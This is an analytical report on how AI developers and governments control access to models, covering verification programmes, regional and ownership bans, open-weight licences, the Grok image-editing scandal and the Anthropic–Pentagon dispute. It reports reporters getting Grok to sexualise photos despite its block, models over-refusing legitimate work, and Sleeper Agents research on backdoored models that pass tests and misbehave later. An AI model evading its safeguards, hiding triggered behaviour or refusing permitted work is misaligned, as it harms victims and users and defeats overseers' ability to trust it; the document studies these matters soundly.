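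A developer can use an identity check to learn who someone is, but this is only loosely related to what they intend to do. The check still makes it harder for a banned user to return, and a person who has shown a passport may be less willing to commit a crime that the police could trace.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for help with writing exploits, and 1,000 of them are criminals. Vetting turns away 90% of the criminals, but also 20% of the honest applicants because of missing documents or mistakes. That leaves 100 criminals among 79,300 approved users. The share of criminals has fallen from one in 100 to about one in 800, so the developer can justify much looser filters for this group. But 19,800 honest people are left with the ordinary filters. The 100 remaining criminals are also probably the ones who prepared best, so the developer has to keep monitoring users after approving them.

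Identity checks take honest users' time and some of their privacy. Many security researchers publish under pseudonyms, sometimes because they expose criminals or governments that might retaliate. Such researchers may choose to use a weaker model rather than give a company a copy of their passport. People who lack the required documents can only use the weaker model.

### Bans by region

A regional ban requires almost no effort from people in supported countries, since the developer can check their internet address automatically. It is the harshest access control for people elsewhere, because nothing they can prove about themselves will get them access.

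Users can also easily disguise their location, as the Russian operators behind the International Burke Institute did with VPNs. Anthropic's usage policy has therefore stated since 12 November 2026 that the ban also covers any entity headquartered or legally registered in an unsupported region, or whose majority owners or controllers are there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). A software firm in Singapore would lose access to Claude if a company in an unsupported country bought 51% of it, even if its staff and products stayed the same.

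Anthropic called its ownership rule a clarification of existing policy. The rule makes it harder for a company to get around a regional ban by opening a foreign office. But Anthropic can't tell who owns a company from its internet address, so it has to rely on corporate records, which a determined buyer can obscure with shell companies. The rule will probably work best against large, well-documented firms.

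Nationality is even harder to check. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. If a developer doesn't already know the relevant fact about each user, even a narrow restriction may end up applying to everyone.

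### Verification programmes for cybersecurity

Verification programmes combine several of these controls. Anthropic and OpenAI offer them to people who defend computer systems, with separate tiers for defensive and offensive work. Offensive work here means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.

| Tier | Main work it covers | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals |
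| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a fix works | Organisations and adults applying for themselves |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing, controlled research on vulnerabilities | Businesses and other organisations |

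Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires more evidence for higher tiers of access. An individual applying for Defense Access must describe their security work and show a government photo ID, and may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also attest that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. These security rules matter because anyone who stole a key would also get the relaxed filters. From 15 December 2026, the program no longer allows long-lived keys.

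To get Red Team Access, a testing company must supply one strong professional credential: an accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, the authority to assign numbers in the public catalogue of software flaws (CVEs), or a recent credit for finding one of those flaws. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. An in-house testing team must show that its company runs a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

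Such documents are good evidence that a company does real security work, but weaker evidence about the people who will use the model, who can number up to 75. Anthropic requires background checks on staff, but asks the organisation itself to attest that it does them. A dishonest employee of a reputable firm is therefore probably a greater danger than a fake firm.

Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks, and allows only 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. To qualify, an applicant, even one that runs a power grid, has to name the work it can't do with Red Team Access and show that it has permission to test such systems.

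OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of a product called Daybreak. By April 2026 the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI says individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. A passkey on a phone doesn't count. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. An honest applicant could therefore presumably be refused because their work would do little for wider security.

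### What approval changes and what stays forbidden

Approval relaxes only some filters. Anthropic adjusts its cybersecurity safeguards but leaves those for biology and other subjects in place. A hospital's approved security team can analyse malware more freely but gets no extra help with questions about biological viruses.

At OpenAI, the effect also depends on the model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger model, keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red, according to OpenAI. A defender with only Blue access therefore has to choose between a stronger model and fewer refusals. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, while the newer GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval. Reduced refusals are off by default and apply only to requests for which the user has switched Daybreak on. This is a sensible precaution, because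 even a security team's requests are mostly unrelated to attacks.

Some activities remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic's list includes extortion, election interference, physical damage, the mass destruction of data or devices, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also includes denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. Companies sometimes simulate these attacks on their own sites to test how much traffic they can handle, but Anthropic's description of the programme includes no exception for such tests. The ban on developing new ways to break widely used cryptography also applies to verified users.

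OpenAI defines cyber abuse to include dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. A tester who has permission to attack a hospital's website but then attacks its payroll system has therefore broken the rules, although a filter may not distinguish between the two requests.

Approved users give up some confidentiality in return for access. Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. It keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days, with exceptions for some organisations that already had a zero-retention agreement. It is also introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's infrastructure. Automated checks can still run there, and by default the customer does any human review. This could remove much of the conflict between monitoring and confidentiality, but a customer that misused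 the model would be reviewing its own misconduct.

### Where the programmes fail legitimate users

The most common complaint is likely to be that approved users still get blocked. Anthropic warns that they may meet refusals for allowed work while it refines its safeguards, and OpenAI warns that a request may be too ambiguous to complete safely even with Daybreak Red. For a tester with three days to examine a client's network, an unexplained block on the second day can be as bad as having no access.

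OpenAI also withdrew access from some individual Daybreak Blue users by mistake, because of a technical problem in its verification process. They had to apply again under the current rules. OpenAI apologised and called it "our error", but didn't guarantee that they would get their access back. It would have been fairer to let these users keep their access while OpenAI repeated the checks, except for any it had reason to suspect.

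Applicants who are refused access have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and recommends stronger evidence. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an explanation could help a criminal prepare a better application. But an honest applicant rejected because of a misspelt company name needs to know that, and a criminal would learn very little from it.

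Waiting times for approval vary. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported that a researcher blocked by Anthropic's filters in spring 2026 got approval within three hours. Its author thought the block was right and guessed that public work, such as published research and named vulnerabilities, persuaded Anthropic. This is one case, from an earlier version of the programme that had a single tier. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but says demand is making Red Team reviews take longer. It gives no target for Specialized Access.

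If applicants are judged on their public work, the programmes favour people who already have a reputation. A talented beginner can't get the best tools before finding an important flaw, which requires good tools. Defense Access reduces this problem because individuals can apply for it, but neither company lets individuals apply for the offensive tier, so independent researchers who write exploits for a living are worse off than employees of a testing firm who do the same work.

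Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because their capabilities might be passed on or repurposed. It says it also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access. Both are real risks that an identity check would miss, but screening for them means that an honest company can fail because of its customers or its country's laws, neither of which it can easily change.

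### Life sciences

Deciding who gets access is harder in biology than in cybersecurity. The owner of a computer system can authorize an attack on it, but nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone an escaped pathogen might infect. A developer must instead consider whether the institution seeking access can do dangerous research safely and has a good reason to do it.

Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, but Anthropic's filters redirect requests the company considers dual-use to Opus 5, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The filters now interrupt harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than when Fable 5 launched. Fable 5.1 still redirects life sciences research and development to Opus,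 however, so the change helps students and patients more than laboratories.

Professional researchers have to go through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It gives them access to Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development, and leaves all other safeguards in place. The first participants joined in 2026, and life scientists can now apply. While Anthropic was still setting up the program, it offered academic scientists discounted plans but limited those in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, whereas a physicist could use Fable for almost anything.

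OpenAI has been more selective. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security before admitting them. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. A large pharmaceutical company can meet the program's conditions fairly easily, but a university laboratory studying a neglected tropical disease may work just as carefully and have neither a contract with OpenAI nor a department to negotiate one.

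Caution is easier to defend here than in cybersecurity, because a mistake could kill many people and no one could undo it. But the delay also causes harm that rarely appears in safety reports. If Mythos would have helped a laboratory develop a treatment a year earlier, the restriction harmed the patients who needed that treatment during the year.

### Why OpenAI now approves intermediaries

All these checks depend on the developer knowing who is using the model, and an intermediary can hide this. A model router, for example, has one account with OpenAI and thousands of customers of its own, who can choose among several developers' models and send whatever they like. If OpenAI bans one of those customers from ChatGPT, the same person can open an account with the router, and OpenAI will see only that their requests come from the router.

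Since 20 November 2026, any service that lets third parties directly access OpenAI's models has needed the company's review and approval. OpenAI's October 2025 policy had no such rule. The rule covers model routers and AI gateways, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An approved service has to apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address OpenAI's concerns and enforce the rules consistently. OpenAI says it wants to keep safeguards consistent across the services people use to reach its models.

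The rule moves part of the enforcement to the company that can identify the user. A router knows its customers' names, payment details and earlier requests, so it can close one user's account, whereas OpenAI could only have cut off the router and everyone who relied on it.

The rule exempts deployers, which spares them a return to the reviews of 2021, though they still have to follow the rest of the policy. A tutoring app is clearly exempt and a router clearly isn't, but the rule is unclear about apps that are little more than a chat window connected to a developer's model, because their owner could call the chat window a feature. OpenAI would do well to define direct access by what users can do, for example whether they can ask about any subject and whether the app adds its own instructions or limits.

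The rule burdens honest intermediaries, because a small company that has built a useful router must now wait for approval from OpenAI, which may also be its competitor. Dishonest intermediaries won't apply, so OpenAI still has to find them. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale, and its policy lists two common methods: sending requests through ordinary consumer subscriptions and misrepresenting which product is making them.

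Verification programmes need even tighter limits, because one approved customer could otherwise let unapproved people use a model with relaxed filters. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to resell their access, pass on requests or build it into a product for customers. It also warned in 2026 that it might limit its more permissive models on third-party platforms, where it has less information about users and their purposes, Botcrawl reported. Anthropic allows a security firm to use its access for clients after a separate approval, if the firm's own staff operate the model and review the results. The clients receive a report or repaired code and never write a prompt. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model.

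### Open weights and the Llama case

All of these controls stop working once a developer releases a model's weights. Someone who has downloaded the files doesn't need an account, so the developer has nobody to verify and no traffic to monitor. Only the licence still restricts what that person may do with the model.

Meta's experience with Llama shows how little a licence can achieve alone. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's People's Liberation Army. The researchers had further trained an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer questions on military subjects. They called it ChatBIT and described it as a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They reported that ChatBIT beat some models about 90% as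 capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether ChatBIT had been put into service.

Meta's policy for Llama prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. A company representative told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised. Meta could do little else, since a lawsuit against military researchers in China would have had almost no chance of recovering the model files.

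The harm in this case was probably small. Meta's head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, pointed out that the researchers had used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount by the standards of language models. China also had capable models of its own by then, so an old Llama model was of limited help. The case is much stronger evidence that a licence doesn't stop a state than that Llama gave China an important military advantage.

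Three days after the report, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Until then, the ban had kept out law-abiding American contractors but not the Chinese researchers. This is a general weakness of licences, which are most effective against companies with lawyers and assets, often the users a developer has least reason to fear.

Licences have since diverged. Meta added its own regional restriction in the April 2025 licence for Llama 4, withholding rights to its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from companies based in the European Union. Other developers have dropped restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek had forbidden military use in an earlier licence, but it released its R1 model in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. OpenAI chose the similar Apache licence for its gpt-oss models in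 August 2025, adding a short usage policy that mainly requires users to obey the law.

Prohibitions in a licence are very hard to enforce, so a developer that chooses a permissive licence instead gives up less than it seems to. Prohibitions still have some value, because a large company may avoid a forbidden use even if nobody would find out, and a developer that has banned a use can at least object publicly when someone is caught.

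Decisions about what to release have become more important as a result. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the training data. It then trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and concluded that these versions did not reach the level it classes as high risk. This is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

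Meta has become more selective too. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and in April 2026 it launched its Muse Spark model without releasing the weights. Commercial reasons may have mattered as much as safety. A developer that keeps the weights can later change who gets access, but it can't recall a model after releasing them, even if repeating its tests with better methods gives worse results.

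## Prohibitions that governments demand or oppose

A government may demand a prohibition that a developer has not imposed, or oppose one that the developer wants to keep. In early 2026, regulators in several countries pressed xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from undressing people in photographs, and the US military pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude.

### Duties to forbid, disclose and enforce

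A law can forbid particular uses, make developers disclose their usage policies, or make them act against people who break the rules. A developer can fulfil one of these duties and neglect the others.

The first prohibitions under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act took effect in February 2025. They covered eight practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, scraping photographs from the internet to build facial recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. The prohibitions apply even to uses that a developer's usage policy permits.

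Legislators can name only the uses they know about or foresee, so the Act includes a review procedure. Once a year the European Commission has to assess whether Article 5 needs amending and report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states. Only Parliament and the Council can add a prohibition, though the Commission can add to the Act's list of high-risk uses by a quicker procedure. It makes sense to require more agreement for a ban than for a set of conditions, but it means a harmful new use can stay outside Article 5 long after people have noticed it.

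The Act's documentation rules require providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies but set no minimum content for them. Disclosure still lets deployers see the restrictions before they build a product, and lets regulators compare what a developer forbids with what its model will do. Most open-source models are exempt, but this matters little because anyone can read their licences.

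China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider to act against a user who breaks the law, keep records, and report the violation to the authorities. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a company that uses a model only internally.

A legal duty to enforce prohibitions protects victims the most, but its value depends on what the law forbids. A Chinese provider must act against users who plan fraud, but also against users whose writing the authorities regard as subversive. European legislators avoided this danger by leaving most enforcement of usage policies to developers, but as a result European law does little when a developer enforces its own rules badly.

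### Grok and the pictures of real people

At the end of December 2025, the social network X gave users a button for editing any picture on the site with Grok. Grok's developer, xAI, also owned X. Many users asked Grok to put women into transparent bikinis or sexual poses, and some did the same with pictures of children. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the original photograph, where the victim's followers could see them.

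xAI already had a rule against much of this. Its policy of January 2025 prohibited depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner" and sexualising children. The wording left a gap, since a picture of a woman in a bikini can humiliate her without being pornographic, but the larger failure was that xAI released the tool without filters to match its rule. The misuse was also easy to foresee, because applications such as DeepNude had done the same thing years earlier.

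| Date | What X and xAI did | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Added one-click editing with Grok | |
| 9 January 2026 | Limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers | |
| 10–11 January | | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X |
| 14 January | Announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothes, for all users | California's attorney general opened an investigation |
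| 26 January | | The European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the best-known estimate of the scale. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of an AI tool. From this sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images, or 65%, were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of these showed children. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images over nine days were sexualised pictures of women.

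The group's 65% figure comes from a sample of 20,000, so its sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. The figure for children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample, and the true number could plausibly be from 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of a sexualised image matters much more here than the sampling. The group counted realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it didn't examine the users' prompts. Some of the 3 million images may therefore have shown invented people, people who had consented, or people already wearing a bikini in the original picture. The estimate is good evidence that Grok produced sexualised images on an enormous scale, but it doesn't show how many people were victims.

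### Why xAI's restrictions fell short

Limiting the tool to subscribers probably reduced the number of images, and a payment record makes a user easier to trace. But anyone who paid could still use the tool for the prohibited purpose, and the British government complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. The restriction also covered only X, and non-subscribers could still edit images on Grok's separate app and website.

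The block of 14 January was better targeted because it depended on what the user asked for. X also said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where this was illegal. Under that rule, a victim's protection would depend on where the person making the image was.

The block did not work reliably. In tests that Reuters published in February, reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. The tests were small and the reporters were trying to get past the safeguards, so the results don't measure how often ordinary users succeeded. But a working filter should catch such requests first, because a user who says the subject has not consented removes the usual uncertainty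 about purpose.

Regulators in Britain and Brussels could use laws on online platforms against Grok's images because the images appeared on a large social network. Those laws are much harder to use in many similar cases, such as when a small website digitally undresses people and sends the picture privately to the user.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

European legislators added a ban on nudification apps to Article 5 of the AI Act in response to what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) described as global outrage over Grok. They could move fairly quickly because a bill to amend the Act was already under negotiation. Members of the European Parliament proposed the ban in March 2026, and Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act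 ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The EU AI Act forbids selling, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or alters realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026) reproduces the wording in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* and notes that a second clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

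The ban applies to more than products built for undressing people. When negotiators reached their agreement, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explained that it would also cover systems placed on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Those measures can include safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). This is the most important part of the law for general-purpose developers, because a rule in their usage policy would not be enough and they also have to build safeguards that enforce it.

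The requirement for consent will probably lead developers to block more than the law forbids. An image tool can't verify whether the woman in a photograph has agreed to the edit, so the safe course is to refuse all such edits of real people. This would inconvenience an artist working with a consenting model, but the loss of legitimate uses seems small compared with the harm to victims.

The wording may not cover many of the pictures that caused the outrage. An image of a woman in an ordinary bikini doesn't obviously show her intimate parts or a sexually explicit activity, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate included such images in its count of 3 million. National authorities or courts will have to decide how to treat transparent clothing and suggestive poses. A developer that wants to protect people from humiliation therefore needs a broader rule of its own.

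Enforcement will also be uneven, because regulators can threaten a large company's European revenue but may be unable to locate the anonymous operator of a nudification site. Anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight image model can keep using it privately with little risk of detection. The ban should still make nudification tools harder to find if app stores and payment companies stop dealing with them.

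### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In Anthropic's case, the government wanted fewer prohibitions. Many of the facts are public because the company sued, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records the undisputed facts.

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision.

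Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and the monitoring in Claude Gov only recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't read. The restrictions were promises in a contract, and if the department had broken them, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or from a contractor who mentioned it.

In autumn 2025 the US Department of War asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

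Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human oversight, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". He accepted that military decisions were the department's to make, and offered to help it move to another supplier if Anthropic's terms didn't suit it.

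Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or the government might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

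The department also argued that Anthropic's terms created operational risks. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to that use, and the judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

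Michael's account of the telephone calls, if accurate, is the department's best practical argument. A commander can plan around a clear prohibition, but not around an exception that depends on reaching the company by phone. The parties could have dealt with this by writing the exceptions into the contract, so it was a poor reason to demand the removal of every restriction.

### The supply chain designation

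Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for non-military work.

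The formal designation followed on 3 March. Congress created the power in 2010 because it feared attacks through the global supply chain for information technology. The law defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Hegseth also used a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude risky suppliers.

Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its lines. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

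The government's conduct gives reason to doubt this. Days before Hegseth called Anthropic a danger, he had threatened to treat it as essential. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Officials may still have had security concerns, but people rarely negotiate new business with a company they believe is about to sabotage them.

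### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts because Congress had assigned disputes under the 2018 law to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law | The designation under the 2018 law |
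| First ruling | 26 March 2026: blocked all three | 8 April 2026: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: found for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September: found for the department, 2–1 |

Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the older law. Part of her reasoning depended on evidence that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it. Deployed models don't change, the company can't shut them down, and the department tests each new one before using it. Government lawyers stopped defending the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future model.

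The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of that fear. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the department considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had stressed how unpredictable such models are, and Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

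The technical concern has some basis. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers mostly from Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A determined developer could therefore probably build a model that passed a customer's tests and misbehaved later.

But the same is true of every developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. Anthropic differed in that the department did not trust it, largely because of a dispute that the company had conducted openly. A supplier that planned to sabotage its customer would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. Lin's reasoning about the risk is more convincing, although the D.C. Circuit may be right about how much discretion Congress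 gave the department.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

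For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. After Lin's first ruling, the administration allowed employees and contractors in the rest of the government to continue using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. A contractor may therefore have to keep Claude out of a missile project but be free to use it in a civilian one.

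### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" of Grok on classified systems shortly before the deadline, Axios reported. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement.

OpenAI said its agreement contained limits similar to the ones Anthropic wanted. In the extract it published, the department could use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, except to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and involve its security-cleared staff. After criticism, it announced an added term that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

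OpenAI's term on weapons is weaker than the one Anthropic wanted, because it forbids only what existing law or policy already rules out. American policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons altogether. OpenAI says the contract preserves the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later relaxation would not apply. That is a real protection, but the standard is still the government's.

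The term on surveillance is stronger, though much depends on the word "intentionally". An agency that searches foreign messages and collects Americans' replies could say it didn't intend to monitor Americans. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, and he wrote the memo before OpenAI announced the added term.

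OpenAI's safeguards may have one advantage over Anthropic's bans, which were worded more strictly. If OpenAI can run its own filters on classified work, it has some chance of noticing a violation, whereas Anthropic could not see what the department did with Claude. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI sees, because the full contract is not public.

### The clause on tailored government contracts

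Anthropic says in its current usage policy that it may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the policy's restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities. It will do this only if it judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate to limit the harms that the policy addresses.

The clause allows Claude Gov to do things that the public policy forbids. The policy bans using Claude for battlefield management or to track people without their consent, with no general exception for spies or soldiers. An intelligence agency could hardly work under that rule, but with a tailored contract it might use Claude to track a foreign arms dealer. A police force without such a contract could not use it to track a suspect.

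Tailoring can also correct mistakes unrelated to weapons. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission. A public health laboratory has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, so a rule written for the general public doesn't suit it.

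The reference to legal authorities limits what a customer can ask for. A tax office, for example, has no legal power to conduct cyberattacks, so it has no claim to a contract that permits them. Anthropic must also judge the safeguards adequate, and Hegseth objected to Anthropic having that discretion.

The clause doesn't name any use that a government contract can never permit. Anthropic defended two such limits in court at great cost, but its usage policy doesn't mention them, so the company could give them up in its next contract without changing the policy. It should state both limits in the policy, as OpenAI does with its ban on mass domestic surveillance, and publish at least the categories of use that its government contracts allow. It could do both without revealing military secrets.

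### Should the government define permitted uses?

Hegseth's demand rests on the principle that elected governments should decide what is lawful, and companies should not add further rules. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A military that depends on several suppliers also can't easily work under a different moral code for each one. The objection to private companies making public rules is especially strong in national defence, where a refusal could lead to deaths.

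This is a strong argument against a company that interferes in operations, but a weaker one against a company that declines a contract. An elected government decides what it may do, but that doesn't oblige every supplier to help. A doctor may refuse to take part in a lawful execution, and the state can look for someone else. Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose another AI supplier.

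It can also be unclear which uses are "lawful". The executive branch usually interprets the law first, often in secret, and a court may not review the question for years. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts who read such records themselves could follow only a limited number of people, but a model could use the same records to profile almost everyone, without any legislature having voted for the change.

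Amodei makes a good point about outdated law, but it supports legislation more than it supports a permanent role for Anthropic. If the problem is a gap in the law, a company's ban is a stopgap until Congress closes it. If Congress debated AI surveillance and openly authorised it, Anthropic could still refuse to take part but could no longer argue that lawmakers had failed to consider the question.

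### May a supplier refuse?

Anthropic's two reasons for refusing deserve different treatment. The claim that Claude is too unreliable to control a weapon is empirical. Anthropic knows a great deal about how its model fails, and it can state the model's limits without claiming authority over its customers, just as a manufacturer can say its ladder won't carry two people. But the claim can be tested, and Anthropic should drop it if Claude becomes reliable enough. The department also has relevant knowledge about how a weapon would operate and how often soldiers make the same mistakes.

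A claim that a use is wrong doesn't expire in this way, and a developer has no special expertise to support it. Refusing on these grounds rests on the ordinary freedom not to take part in something one objects to. People who sympathise with Anthropic can test this principle on a refusal they would dislike. Under the same principle, an AI company's owner who distrusts vaccines could refuse to let a health ministry use the company's model to plan a vaccination campaign, and the ministry would have to find another supplier.

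That result is tolerable only if there is another supplier. Hegseth said the department had many, which weakened his case for punishing Anthropic, because a company can't veto a customer's plans if the customer can replace it. If one developer had a model far ahead of all others, its refusal could deny a government something it badly needed. The government might then be justified in compelling the developer, but through a law with clear limits, compensation and court review. Threatening to ruin the company is much worse, because it also frightens suppliers who haven't refused anything.

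A refusal is also easier to defend if the supplier makes it before the work starts, puts it in writing and helps the customer leave. Secretly weakening a model would be indefensible even for a good cause, because the customer might rely on the model in an emergency. Anthropic mostly met this standard, since it had written its limits into its terms from the beginning and offered an orderly transition. Its weakest point was its reported offer to grant exceptions by telephone.

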